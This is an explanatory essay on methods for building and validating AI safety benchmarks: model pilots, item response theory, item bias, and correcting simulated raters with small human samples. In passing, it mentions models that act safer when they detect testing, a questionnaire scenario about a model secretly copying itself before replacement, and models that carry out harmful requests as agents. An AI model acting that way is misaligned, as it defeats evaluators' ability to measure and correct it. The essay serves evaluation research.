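Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, built a benchmark with no human standard. They took prompts from DICES, used one model to sort them by topic and another to write more for the rarer topics, and had three models rate the results for safety. They deliberately left out human ratings, partly to avoid raters' subjectivity. They report a reliability of 0.87 for GPT-4o, but this figure compares how much its scores differ between topics with how much they differ within a topic. GPT-4o could therefore get a high figure by giving every prompt about drugs one score and every prompt about politics another, regardless of how people would rate those prompts.

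Naseem and colleagues also treat small differences between demographic groups as a sign that the method is robust. Small differences are accurate only if the real groups also differ little, and a comparison with the human ratings in DICES could have tested whether they do.

PluriHarms gives a rough idea of what such a team might lose. The harm levels that DeepSeek assigned when it wrote the prompts had a rank correlation of 0.59 with people's average ratings. If the same correlation held for the 60 pairs and both sets of ratings roughly followed a bell curve, the model's top 30 would include about 21 of the 30 pairs that people found most harmful, compared with 15 for a random choice. The correlation would probably be higher for less borderline items, and a newer model rating finished prompts might also do better. But the ranking would still contain errors, and if it served as the answer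 key, every judge would lose marks for disagreeing with those errors.

Human labels on the final 30 pairs would remove most of the circularity, but some could remain in how the pairs were selected. If the team used simulated raters to find the controversial pairs and sent only those to people, it would miss any pairs on which the simulated raters all agreed but people would have disagreed with each other.

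## Trying out safety items on models

If models will take the finished test, their responses to the draft items are real pilot data rather than simulated data. A refusal benchmark, for example, is meant to record how a model without a persona responds to a harmful request. When the same model plays a 52-year-old nurse, however, its rating is a guess at what a nurse would say.

Trying out items on a model can look the same whether the test is meant for people or for models. Liu and colleagues gave algebra questions to GPT-3.5 without describing a student, and used its answers as a stand-in for those of undergraduates. If the test had been for language models, they would not have needed the undergraduates, because GPT-3.5 would have belonged to the population taking the test.

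A model pilot also takes few resources. Trying 60 draft requests on 70 models takes only 4,200 responses, and the team doesn't have to recruit anyone. A team can pilot refusal items straight away, because the item writers have already decided which requests a model should refuse. For the 60 request-and-reply pairs in the running example, though, the team needs to collect human ratings first, because it can't score the automated judges without them.

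### Running the pilot

The models should differ widely in how safely they behave, because models that all respond alike reveal little about the items. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They used the responses of 40 to 91 models to flag suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks, and reviewers then checked 50 flagged items per benchmark. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the checked items had real faults. In a separate test on school mathematics questions, this share rose as they added more models and organisations.

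The team scores each response as safe (1) or unsafe (0) and enters the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes a textbook on measuring AI, calls this a response matrix. Here is an invented one, with the models in order of how safely they responded to the rest of the test:

| Model | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
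|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safest) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F (least safe) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every model passes request 1 and fails request 2, so neither helps to rank the models. The usual advice is to drop such items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. It dropped items with no variation or no responses, which left 5,067 of the original 5,255.

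A safety team should be more careful than a school examiner about deleting these items. Request 1 could help detect that a future model has lost a basic safeguard, and request 2 may involve a danger no developer has dealt with yet. It would be sensible to leave both out of the ranking but keep them on a separate list.

Request 4 is suspicious because only the less safe models pass it. Truong and colleagues look for items like this, whose results correlate negatively with those of other items. In AIR-Bench, they found a slang-filled prompt for a graphic-novel character, a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" who schemes her way up the corporate ladder. "Bird" is British slang for a woman. Models that took "bird" literally wrote stories about actual birds. These stories contained no ethnic stereotype, so these models scored better than models that interpreted the word correctly.

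A human pilot could easily have missed this fault, since British readers would have understood the word. It could also miss some scoring errors. In the mathematics benchmark, the automatic scorer marked "$7.00" wrong because it expected "$7", and nobody could have discovered this by reading the question. A model pilot can therefore find some faults that neither real nor simulated people would find.

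Scoring can also add noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested 16 models, the typical model's result changed on 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. It changed on 25% of the items in TruthfulQA, where the scorer measures an answer's similarity to reference answers. One response per item may be too few for a benchmark like TruthfulQA. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions of IRT that use pass rates or probabilities instead of a 1 or 0, so a team could run each item several times and enter the share of safe responses.

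### How many models are enough

Request 3 perfectly separates the three safest models from the rest, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit when the team fits an IRT model. A higher discrimination makes the curve in the IRT formula steeper, and a steeper curve always fits a perfect split better. Perfect splits are rare when thousands of pupils take a test, but many will occur by chance when a few dozen models answer thousands of items.

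Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much this matters by dividing their models into two random halves and fitting each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Most of it had been due to luck, since only 28% remained on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar benchmark. At the AdvBench rate, an average discrimination of 5 in the first half would have fallen to 1.4 in the second.

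The researchers addressed this with regularization, which pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values unless the data strongly support them. This raised the figures to 68% and 76%. Part of the improvement is probably automatic, since pulling both sets of estimates towards the same values makes them agree more even if it doesn't help in choosing better items. But the results without regularization are a good reason not to choose items by their raw discrimination.

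Researchers disagree widely about how many models are needed. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) reports that ordinary IRT gave unusable estimates of difficulty and discrimination with 50 models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) found 12 models enough for stable estimates of difficulty. Those 12 ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they probably varied more in ability than a random dozen. The test was also easier to pass, because it checked whether the estimates stayed stable when the researchers left out one model, and stable estimates can still be wrong. A dozen varied models may be enough to sort draft items into easy, medium and hard, but probably not to find the items with the best discrimination.

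### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model does so well that the scores barely distinguish them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages the results of five safety benchmarks. Of the four that test responses to harmful requests, three had average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, which averaged 0.67, had scores that varied enough for a detailed analysis.

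Spagliardi and colleagues found the same problem in Anthropic Red Team, one of those three benchmarks, where 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of the items. IRT still separated these models, placing two with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 nearly five units apart in estimated ability. On 1,000 items, those scores correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one, which is a large difference if each could cause harm. But estimates at the ceiling depend on a small number of difficult items, so a few bad labels could change the order of the models.

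A pilot can detect saturation before release. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) excluded a benchmark if the normalised gap between the best model's score and the median model's was below 0.05. Four of its 56 benchmarks failed this test. A team can easily apply the same rule to a draft, and if the draft fails, the team should write harder items before doing anything more elaborate.

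### What the scores measure

A single safety score makes sense only if the items measure roughly the same thing. The team can test this by checking whether models that do well on some items also do well on others, or whether several separate abilities are needed to explain the results.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for common factors behind the eight estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their statistical criteria favoured two factors over three, so the safest conclusion is that more than one factor is needed.

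| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model judges them |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A smaller program compares or classifies them |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program searches for set phrases |

The scoring methods in the last column may also explain the factors, because the two coincide. AdvBench contains plainly harmful requests, much like HarmBench, yet it falls in the same factor as a health benchmark that also searches for set phrases. Desai and colleagues found good evidence that scoring can have this effect. They compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and separated those that use a language model as a judge from the rest. Two benchmarks ranked models much more similarly if both used such a judge or if neither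 did, and claiming to measure the same concept no longer predicted similar rankings. A team that finds two dimensions in its pilot should therefore read some responses and check the scoring before it concludes that safety has two parts.

Some benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and its results correlated negatively with those of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (between −0.67 and −0.77), so the results partly cancel out in a plain average of the three. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed OR-Bench-Hard before averaging all eight benchmarks, 25 random items reproduced the ranking of models much better (a correlation of 0.82, up from 0.65). But the reversed score rewards unnecessary refusals, so a model could raise it by refusing everything. Reporting the two kinds of item separately would be better.

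#### More than one dimension in HarmBench

Dimensions can also differ within a benchmark. Stewart and colleagues took the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items, hid a fifth of them, and tested how well different statistical models predicted the hidden responses. They measured error by log loss, which is lower when a statistical model gives a higher probability to the actual result. The third column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the actual result.

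| Statistical model | Log loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| The average pass rate for every response | 0.63 | 53% |
| One dimension, two-parameter IRT | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, one-parameter IRT | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, three-parameter IRT | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, two-parameter IRT | 0.258 | 77% |

The first row is calculated from the pass rate of 0.67. The three dimensions correspond to three kinds of item: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 probably overstates the advantage of using three dimensions, because the two-parameter model did worse than the one-parameter model, which is a special case of it. That suggests the two-parameter model had trouble estimating so many quantities from 81 models. The three-parameter model, which allows even the least safe models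 some minimum chance of passing, is a fairer comparison. Three dimensions still did better in all five tests, but by a much smaller margin.

Much of the separation probably comes from the copyright items, since whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends partly on whether it can remember it. When Stewart and colleagues removed those items, using two dimensions instead of one lowered the loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. A developer could reasonably keep one score for the other two kinds of request and report copyright separately. The results also suggest that a team with a small pilot should try the one-parameter model first, even though discrimination varies between items.

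### Choosing a short test

Once the team has estimated each item's properties, it can look for a small set that gives nearly the same result as the full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected 25 items for each factor using three quarters of their models, then tested the selection on the rest. The typical error in estimating refusal strictness was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. For truthfulness, the errors were 0.041 and 0.048. Careful selection hardly helped for contextual harm, where the errors were 0.065 and 0.067.

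An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier responses, giving harder items to models that have done well. Estimates of the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had 18% to 34% less error when they came from about ten adaptive items than from ten random ones. Using so few items would cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97% to 99%. With 50 items, adaptive selection lost most of its advantage, and random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

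Spagliardi and colleagues found much the same on SimpleSafety, which at 100 items is the closest in size to the team's draft. Model rankings from the best fixed set of 20 items chosen with IRT had a correlation of 0.90 with rankings from the full benchmark, compared with 0.75 for 20 random items. With 63 items, the correlations were 0.98 for IRT and 0.96 for random selection. On HarmBench, random selection did about as well as IRT.

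A team that keeps 30 of 60 refusal items is therefore unlikely to gain much accuracy from elaborate selection. It would probably benefit more from using the pilot to find broken items and scoring errors, because a short test that perfectly reproduces the full score also reproduces any errors in that score.

### Item bias between developers

An item may favour one developer's models over another's. To check for this, the team has to compare models that are equally safe overall, because otherwise every item would seem biased towards the safer developer. Test makers call a difference that remains in this comparison differential item functioning, and they use the same check to find exam questions that are unfairly hard for one group of pupils.

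Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and looked for items on which the two developers' models differed within a band. With a single HarmBench score as the measure of ability, they flagged 13 of 398 items. When they measured ability separately for direct, embedded and copyright requests, they flagged only one. A second statistical method flagged 17 items with the single score and 2 with the separate scores.

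Suppose, for example, that a quarter of the items concern copyright. Developer X's models refuse 90% of those and 60% of the others, while developer Y's models refuse 60% and 70%. Both refuse 67.5% overall (0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 60 = 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 70), so they count as equally safe. Copyright items will then seem biased towards X and the others towards Y, although nothing is wrong with any single item. Comparing models that are equally good at refusing copyright requests removes this false appearance of bias.

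But the finer comparison can also hide real differences. The researchers calculated the separate scores from the same items they were checking, so if a developer's models had a real advantage on a group of items, their score for that group could include that advantage and the comparison would miss it. The small sample and the similarity between models from one developer may also have produced some of the original flags. The drop from 13 to 1 is therefore good evidence that the single score mixes different abilities, but weaker evidence that HarmBench treats the two developers equally. A team that finds a flagged item in its own pilot should read the responses before deleting the item.

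The researchers also compared closed models with openly available ones. The closed models averaged 0.776 and the open ones 0.507, but the researchers flagged no items, so a large difference in safety is not evidence of item bias.

### Related models and future models

Seventy models amount to fewer than seventy independent test-takers, because developers release several sizes and versions of the same model, and some build on models from other companies. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they share a developer or base architecture, and that more accurate models also have more similar errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), related models still had similar errors after the researchers accounted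 for ability and item difficulty. Of 276 pairs of models, the two whose remaining errors matched best were a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models.

Survey researchers have a formula for the same problem, which arises when they interview several people from one household:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number from each developer and r is the correlation between models from the same developer. With 60 models, six from each of ten developers, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 60 / 3.5, or about 17. Adding a seventh model from each developer would raise it only to 17.5, while adding six models from an eleventh developer would raise it to nearly 19. Desai and colleagues accounted for this correlation by resampling whole families of models instead of single models when they calculated their margins of error.

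Using models to choose items can also make the finished benchmark unfair to other models from the same developers. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, chose its items with the help of a panel of models from five developers. Meta's models scored 0.12 higher on items chosen without a Meta model, and the corresponding difference for DeepSeek's and xAI's models was 0.07. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the panel models themselves, so the selection had also lowered the scores of related models. For OpenAI and Google, the effect was too small to matter. A safety team that keeps the requests its pilot models fail could penalise related models in the same way.

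Both IRT studies of safety benchmarks tested their short versions on models held out at random, so the models used to select the items probably included close relatives of the test models. The short versions may work less well on a model from a new developer. To check, a team could hold out every model from one developer, select items using the remaining models, and see how well the short version ranks the held-out ones.

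Future models pose a harder problem. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination describe how it works for the models tested, and are not properties of the item itself. If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, half of the models with an ability of 0 pass it, but 99% of models with an ability of 3 do. If models improve that much after the pilot, the item will be useless for ranking them. It makes sense to include some requests that nearly all current models fail, and to repeat the pilot as new models appear. Truong and colleagues suggest updating the models every quarter.

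Some evidence suggests that broader patterns last longer. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and their main findings held in both groups. But those findings concern how benchmarks relate to one another, and a benchmark's relationship to the others can stay the same even as many of its items become too easy.

Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a pilot may record safer responses than users would get.

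### Labels and realism

A model pilot can't show whether an item's label agrees with human judgment. Suppose every model refuses to list the household medicines most dangerous to toddlers. They all pass if the benchmark labels the request harmful and fail if it labels the request harmless. Their responses are the same either way, so they can't show which label is right, whereas a worried parent in a human pilot would probably have a strong opinion about it.

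For questions with factual answers, the pilot can at least suggest which labels to check. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the pattern of models' answers to flag likely errors in existing benchmarks. About 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. When the most capable models all choose an answer that the key marks wrong, the error is often in the key.

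The same reasoning is much less reliable for judging harm. Strong models usually agree on a chemistry question because they know the chemistry, but they may agree on a borderline request because their developers trained them on similar policies. Treating their agreement as the correct label would bring back the circular labels described in the previous section. People should therefore review flagged harm items.

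A model pilot also cannot show whether an item resembles anything a user would write. A model will respond even to a stilted or absurd request, and the response matrix does not record whether the request was believable. The undergraduates who reviewed the SafeTutors items could judge whether a real student would ask such a question. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, establishing whether a benchmark measures what it claims to requires evidence that "no purely statistical procedure can provide".

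### From answers to actions

Many safety items describe a situation and have the model say what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are a poor guide to how agents behave. Agents are language models connected to software that lets them use tools and act over many steps.

One of their examples concerns a model that will soon be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model would read a few sentences explaining this and mentioning that it could secretly copy itself, then answer whether it would. A real agent would find the news in an email, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and other office chatter, and nobody would suggest copying itself. The agent could also break a harmful plan into small steps that each look innocent, change its approach after seeing the results, and use stored memories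 and longer reasoning that a single answer doesn't involve.

They also cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents, even without a trick to get around their safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and consider it an open question how far questionnaire answers predict what agents do. The answers may be a good guide to some kinds of behaviour, but researchers will have to show this for each kind.

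The criticism applies most strongly to hypothetical questions, including the multiple-choice items in SafetyBench. It applies less to direct requests in a benchmark of chatbots, because a chatbot that gives a stranger instructions for a weapon has already done what the benchmark is meant to detect. A pilot of direct requests doesn't record the behaviour that a benchmark of agents is meant to detect, and the cited experiments suggest that its results would often look too safe.

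A team that wants to measure agents should pilot its items on agents, with the tools and software they will have in the final test. This costs more because each item becomes a task with many steps, so the team might start with 20 items and also give the same models those situations as plain questions. If the two versions rank the models very differently, the plain questions can't replace the agent tasks.

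## Combining simulated answers with a small human pilot

A team that can pilot only some of its items on people can use the human answers to measure the error in the simulated answers and correct for it. Statisticians have methods for doing this without letting the model's mistakes bias the result. The correction works well in tests, but the simulated answers then usually add little to what the human answers show on their own.

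For the 60 draft pairs, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose a model, a prompt and a set of personas, and simulate ratings for all 60 pairs.
2. Before anyone rates a pair, deposit the simulated ratings in a public registry, along with the ranking they produce and the standard they have to meet. The Baltimore researchers did this with their survey questions.
3. Draw 20 of the 60 pairs at random and have 25 people rate each one.
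4. Compare the human and simulated ratings of those 20 pairs, looking at their averages, order and spread.
5. Use the gaps to correct the simulated ratings.
6. Decide how many more people to ask, and about which pairs.

Twenty pairs are enough to reveal a bad failure but too few to establish a success, because a correlation of 0.7 between the two rankings would have a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.88.

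### Why the subset must be random

A human pilot limited to the pairs that did well in the simulation, which the team expects to keep, can't measure the simulation's error on the other pairs. Suppose the simulated ratings are 0.2 points too high on the 30 pairs they rank as most harmful, and 0.6 too low on the other 30. A team that checked only the first group would subtract 0.2 from every rating, which would increase the error on the second group to 0.8. It would also miss any pair that people would find alarming but the simulated respondents rated harmless.

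*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this problem called design-based supervised learning. It is meant for researchers who have a model label thousands of texts, for instance as hate speech or not, and have experts label a few of them. The corrected results are valid in large samples, however bad the model's labels are, as long as the researcher knows the chance that each text goes to the experts and no text has a chance of zero.

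Pairs can have different chances of selection. The team could draw 15 of the 30 pairs that the simulation ranks as most harmful and 5 of the other 30, if it then counts each gap in the first group twice and each gap in the second six times. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, suggests concentrating human answers where the model is least confident. That is compatible with this weighting if every pair has some chance of selection.

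Random selection also helps with memorization. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain that a researcher who defines a complete set of items and tests a random sample of them can estimate the model's accuracy on the whole set, even if the model has memorized some of them. The estimate covers only that set, so good results on the 60 pairs would not guarantee good results on next year's pairs.

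### Rectification

Rectification means correcting an estimate from simulated answers with a smaller set of human answers. Suppose the team wants to know what share of people would call the painkiller reply harmful, meaning a rating of 4 or 5. Of 1,000 simulated respondents, 62% do. Fifty real people then rate the reply, and the model simulates each of those 50 from a description of them. Of the people, 50% call the reply harmful, compared with 60% of their simulated counterparts. The model is 10 points too high wherever the team can check it, so the team subtracts 10 points:

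corrected estimate = simulated mean + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

0.62 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.52

The same sum can be written as 0.50 + (0.62 − 0.60), which is the human figure plus a small adjustment from the simulation. The adjustment is positive because the simulated answers rate the reply harmful slightly less often for these 50 people than for the other 1,000. With only 50 people, the human figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so an adjustment of 2 points hardly matters.

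The method assumes that the 50 people come from the same population as the 1,000 personas. If all 50 were students, the gap would measure the model's error only for students.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use a more flexible version, based on a method called prediction-powered inference. It multiplies every simulated answer by a weight, λ:

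corrected estimate = λ × simulated mean + average of (human answer − λ × simulated answer)

A weight of 1 gives an estimate of 0.52, as above. A weight of 0 leaves out the simulation and gives 0.50, and a weight of 0.3 gives 0.506. The researcher normally uses the data to choose the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

#### Pairs that nobody has rated

The team can rectify the rating of a particular pair only if people rate that pair. For the 40 pairs outside the random subset, it can only apply what it learned from the other 20. If simulated ratings were 0.4 too low on average, it could add 0.4 to all 40, but this wouldn't change their order. Hullman and colleagues describe a finer correction, developed by Ludwig and colleagues, that predicts the error in each case from its features. For example, the team might find that the model underrates medical replies and overrates insults,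 and correct each topic separately. But with 20 pairs spread over four topics, it would have to estimate each correction from only about five pairs.

It is probably better to use the simulation to decide which pairs people should rate next. Suppose the human averages of the 60 pairs have a standard deviation of 0.7, and the simulated averages correlate with them at 0.71, as in Baltimore. After correction, the simulated averages would typically be off by about 0.5. If the team wanted the 30 most harmful pairs, it could ask people about every remaining pair whose corrected rating was within 0.5 of the cut-off. That would be about 27 of the 40, assuming the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. People would then rate 47 pairs instead of 60, giving 1,175 ratings instead of 1,500, and about one of the 13 unrated pairs would be on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the correlation in the random subset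 were much lower than 0.71, it would be safer to have people rate everything.

### How much the simulated answers add

With n people and N other simulated respondents, the variance of the corrected estimate is

λ² × Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − λ × simulated) / n

The first term shrinks towards zero as the team adds simulated respondents. The second doesn't, because it depends on how well the model predicts the n real people. With the best weight and unlimited simulation, what remains is the variance of the human answers times (1 − ρ²) / n, where ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and its simulation. The effective sample size, meaning the number of people who would give the same precision without any simulation, is therefore at most

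n / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation (ρ) | 100 people count as |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

This correlation is across people answering one question, so it can be low even if the model ranks the questions well. If all the simulated respondents give a pair a 3, their answers don't vary and the simulation contributes nothing. Simulation will probably help little with harm ratings. In the PluriHarms study, raters' traits explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in ratings. If traits explained a similar share of the disagreement about a single pair, even a perfect model of their effects would make a pilot of 100 people only as precise as one of 102 to 108.

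#### Tests of the correction

Krsteski and colleagues tried the method on three American survey questions: what people had eaten the day before (converted to calories), whether they were better off than their parents had been at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used four fairly small language models and four ways of simulating respondents, and made the correction with 100 human answers. The table shows results averaged over the three questions, with errors as percentages of the true average.

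| How the model simulated people | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected with best weight | Change in effective sample, λ = 1 | Change in effective sample, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From demographic facts | 56% | 4.3% | −32% | +4.5% |
| From personas based on earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | −36% | +6.9% |
| After fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the survey | 35% | 2.8% | −37% | +1.7% |
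| After fine-tuning on other survey questions | 86% | 3.5% | −43% | +1.6% |

Without correction, all four did worse than a crude baseline that used the previous day's diet for the first question and random answers for the other two. The baseline's average error was 24%. The correction removed most of the error because it used answers from 100 people, and those answers alone would also have given an unbiased average. The last column shows how much the simulation added. The largest gain on any question was 14%, for diet, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

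Giving the simulated answers full weight made the estimates less precise than using the 100 people alone, because subtracting a poor prediction from each human answer adds noise. If human and simulated answers have the same variance, full weight improves precision only when their correlation is above 0.5. The best weights averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the method avoided losing precision mostly by giving the simulated answers little weight.

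The researchers also found that correcting the overall average can make a group's average worse. On the diet question, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A benchmark team that wanted to compare parents with other adults would therefore need enough people in each group to correct each average separately. Human answers used for fine-tuning also can't be used for the correction. With 1,000 answers to divide between the two, bias was lowest when 200 went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction.

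Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose treating human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions. The simulated decisions were therefore worth paying for only if each cost less than 1.3% as much as a human one. Moral dilemmas are probably closer to harm ratings than diet is, and the gain was about the same as the best result for diet.

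Egami and colleagues tested some material that resembles safety items, although their model labelled texts rather than simulating people. On a toxicity task, the model, Flan-UL2, labelled only 57% of the texts correctly and was 35 percentage points off on the share that were toxic. Correcting its labels with 100 human ones removed nearly all the bias, but the typical error was still 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone. On a misinformation task, the model was right 78% of the time, and the typical error fell from 5.0 points with human labels alone to 4.3 with the correction, about what 135 human labels would give. The method works better with more accurate models, so these 2023 results may understate what current models could add.

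Simulated answers would save only about $21 on the 60 pairs. At a correlation of 0.35, 22 raters per pair would give the same precision as 25. That saves 180 ratings, which cost roughly 12 cents each at the PluriHarms rate. The weight would also be hard to estimate. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a version of the method with a separate weight for each item, but with 25 raters a true correlation of 0.2 could easily be estimated as 0 or 0.4, so a team would probably do better to estimate one weight from all the pairs. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides free software for experiments that combine human and simulated answers.

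### How many people a simulation is worth

Rectification starts from a human sample and measures what the simulation adds. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, asked how many human respondents a simulation can replace on a question that no human has answered. The number of simulated answers doesn't show this, because adding more doesn't remove the model's bias.

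The method uses old questions whose human results are known. For each question, it calculates a confidence interval from the first few simulated answers, widens it by a fixed factor, and checks whether it contains the human average. It then adds more simulated answers, which narrows the intervals, and stops before too many of them miss the human average. The number of simulated answers per question at that point, adjusted for the widening, estimates how many human respondents the model is equivalent to.

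On 385 opinion questions from Pew, simulated answers from GPT-4o, the best of eight models, were about as informative as answers from 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, no model matched more than about 20 people. For a yes-or-no question, a poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points, and a poll of 20 has one of about 22. The figure of 58 may be too high for a draft item, since GPT-4o may have memorized some of Pew's results. The method also needs many old questions similar to the new one. With 20 of them, the guaranteed coverage of Huang and colleagues' 95% interval falls to about 63%, so the team's random subset would be far too small.

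For ranking, a simulation can be worth much less. Assume again that the 60 human averages have a standard deviation of 0.7 and that ratings of one pair have a standard deviation of 1. If k people rate each pair, the correlation between their averages and the true ones is

√(0.49 / (0.49 + 1/k))

This is 0.70 for two people, 0.84 for five and 0.96 for 25. The Baltimore simulation, at 0.71, did about as well as two raters per pair would here. Two raters for each of 60 pairs would take 120 ratings and cost about $14 in wages at the PluriHarms rate. Recruiting and organising people costs more than that, but claims that simulation saves money on harm ratings should start from this comparison.

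### When simulated answers count as evidence

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies for using simulated answers. Some researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then trust it in similar ones. Others use simulation to find promising ideas and then test those on people. A third group calibrates, using a correction such as rectification to combine human and simulated answers. Hullman and colleagues argue that only calibration gives the statistical guarantees needed to confirm a hypothesis, though the other two strategies can be useful for exploration.

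The first strategy can mislead even when the model is highly accurate, because the model's errors may be related to what is being studied. In a computer-generated example, Egami and colleagues used labels that were 90% accurate to estimate the effects of several characteristics, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Similarly, a model that rated harm slightly too strictly when simulating parents and slightly too leniently when simulating everyone else could be accurate on average and still produce a false difference between the groups.

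Simulating first and testing later is closer to what a pilot does, and it is safer because the final test uses people. It can still waste effort. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues' study of 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that people had not shown. If both figures came from the same model, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that people show the effect. Ranking candidates is more promising than testing each one, but Hullman and colleagues warn that the ranking will be coarser than it looks. They suggest that laboratories publish their simulated results alongside the human ones so that others can learn how much coarser it is.

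They also ask whether researchers with enough human data to correct a model would "be just as happy using human responses alone". For a harm pilot of this size, I expect the answer is usually yes.

#### Guidance from survey researchers

The task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research distinguishes three uses of simulated respondents. In the first, researchers test a draft survey on them before giving it to people, to find broken question sequences, ambiguous wording and unexpected combinations of answers. In the second, researchers use simulated answers to fill gaps in human data. Rothschild and colleagues consider this riskier, especially if the gap is a group with few or no human respondents, because a language model extrapolates in ways that nobody can inspect. In the third and riskiest, simulated answers replace human answers altogether.

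It also predicts that simulation will be least accurate for the people who are most expensive to reach. This is a problem for a benchmark team that wants to simulate pharmacists or rural grandparents because it can't afford to recruit them. Rectification falls under the second use, but it avoids the worst of the risk if the human sample includes every group the team wants to describe.

Researchers must disclose which tasks AI performed, how many human respondents took part, and how people validated and oversaw the work. Studies that others need to reproduce or audit should disclose more. The task force also tells researchers to set their standards for acceptable performance before they rely on a tool, and not to let language models be the only judges of other models' output. A benchmark's developers could meet the basic disclosure requirement in a few sentences. For example, they could state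 that 200 simulated respondents ranked 60 draft pairs and 25 people rated each of 20 randomly chosen pairs, then report how well the two sets of results agreed.

Readers need to see the prompts to assess a simulated pilot, but some researchers are unwilling to disclose them. *Successfully Navigating the Disruption AI will Bring to Survey Research* (Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several members of the task force, rated simulated respondents as "limited impact, high risk". It also reported that several presenters at the association's 2025 conference had called their prompting methods proprietary.

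### A validation study for a safety benchmark

The missing comparison between simulated respondents and a human pilot of a safety benchmark would be fairly cheap to run, and the 60 pairs could serve as the test items. The researchers should choose their model and prompt using a separate set of pairs. They should then register the simulated answers, the analysis code and the passing thresholds before showing any of the 60 pairs to people.

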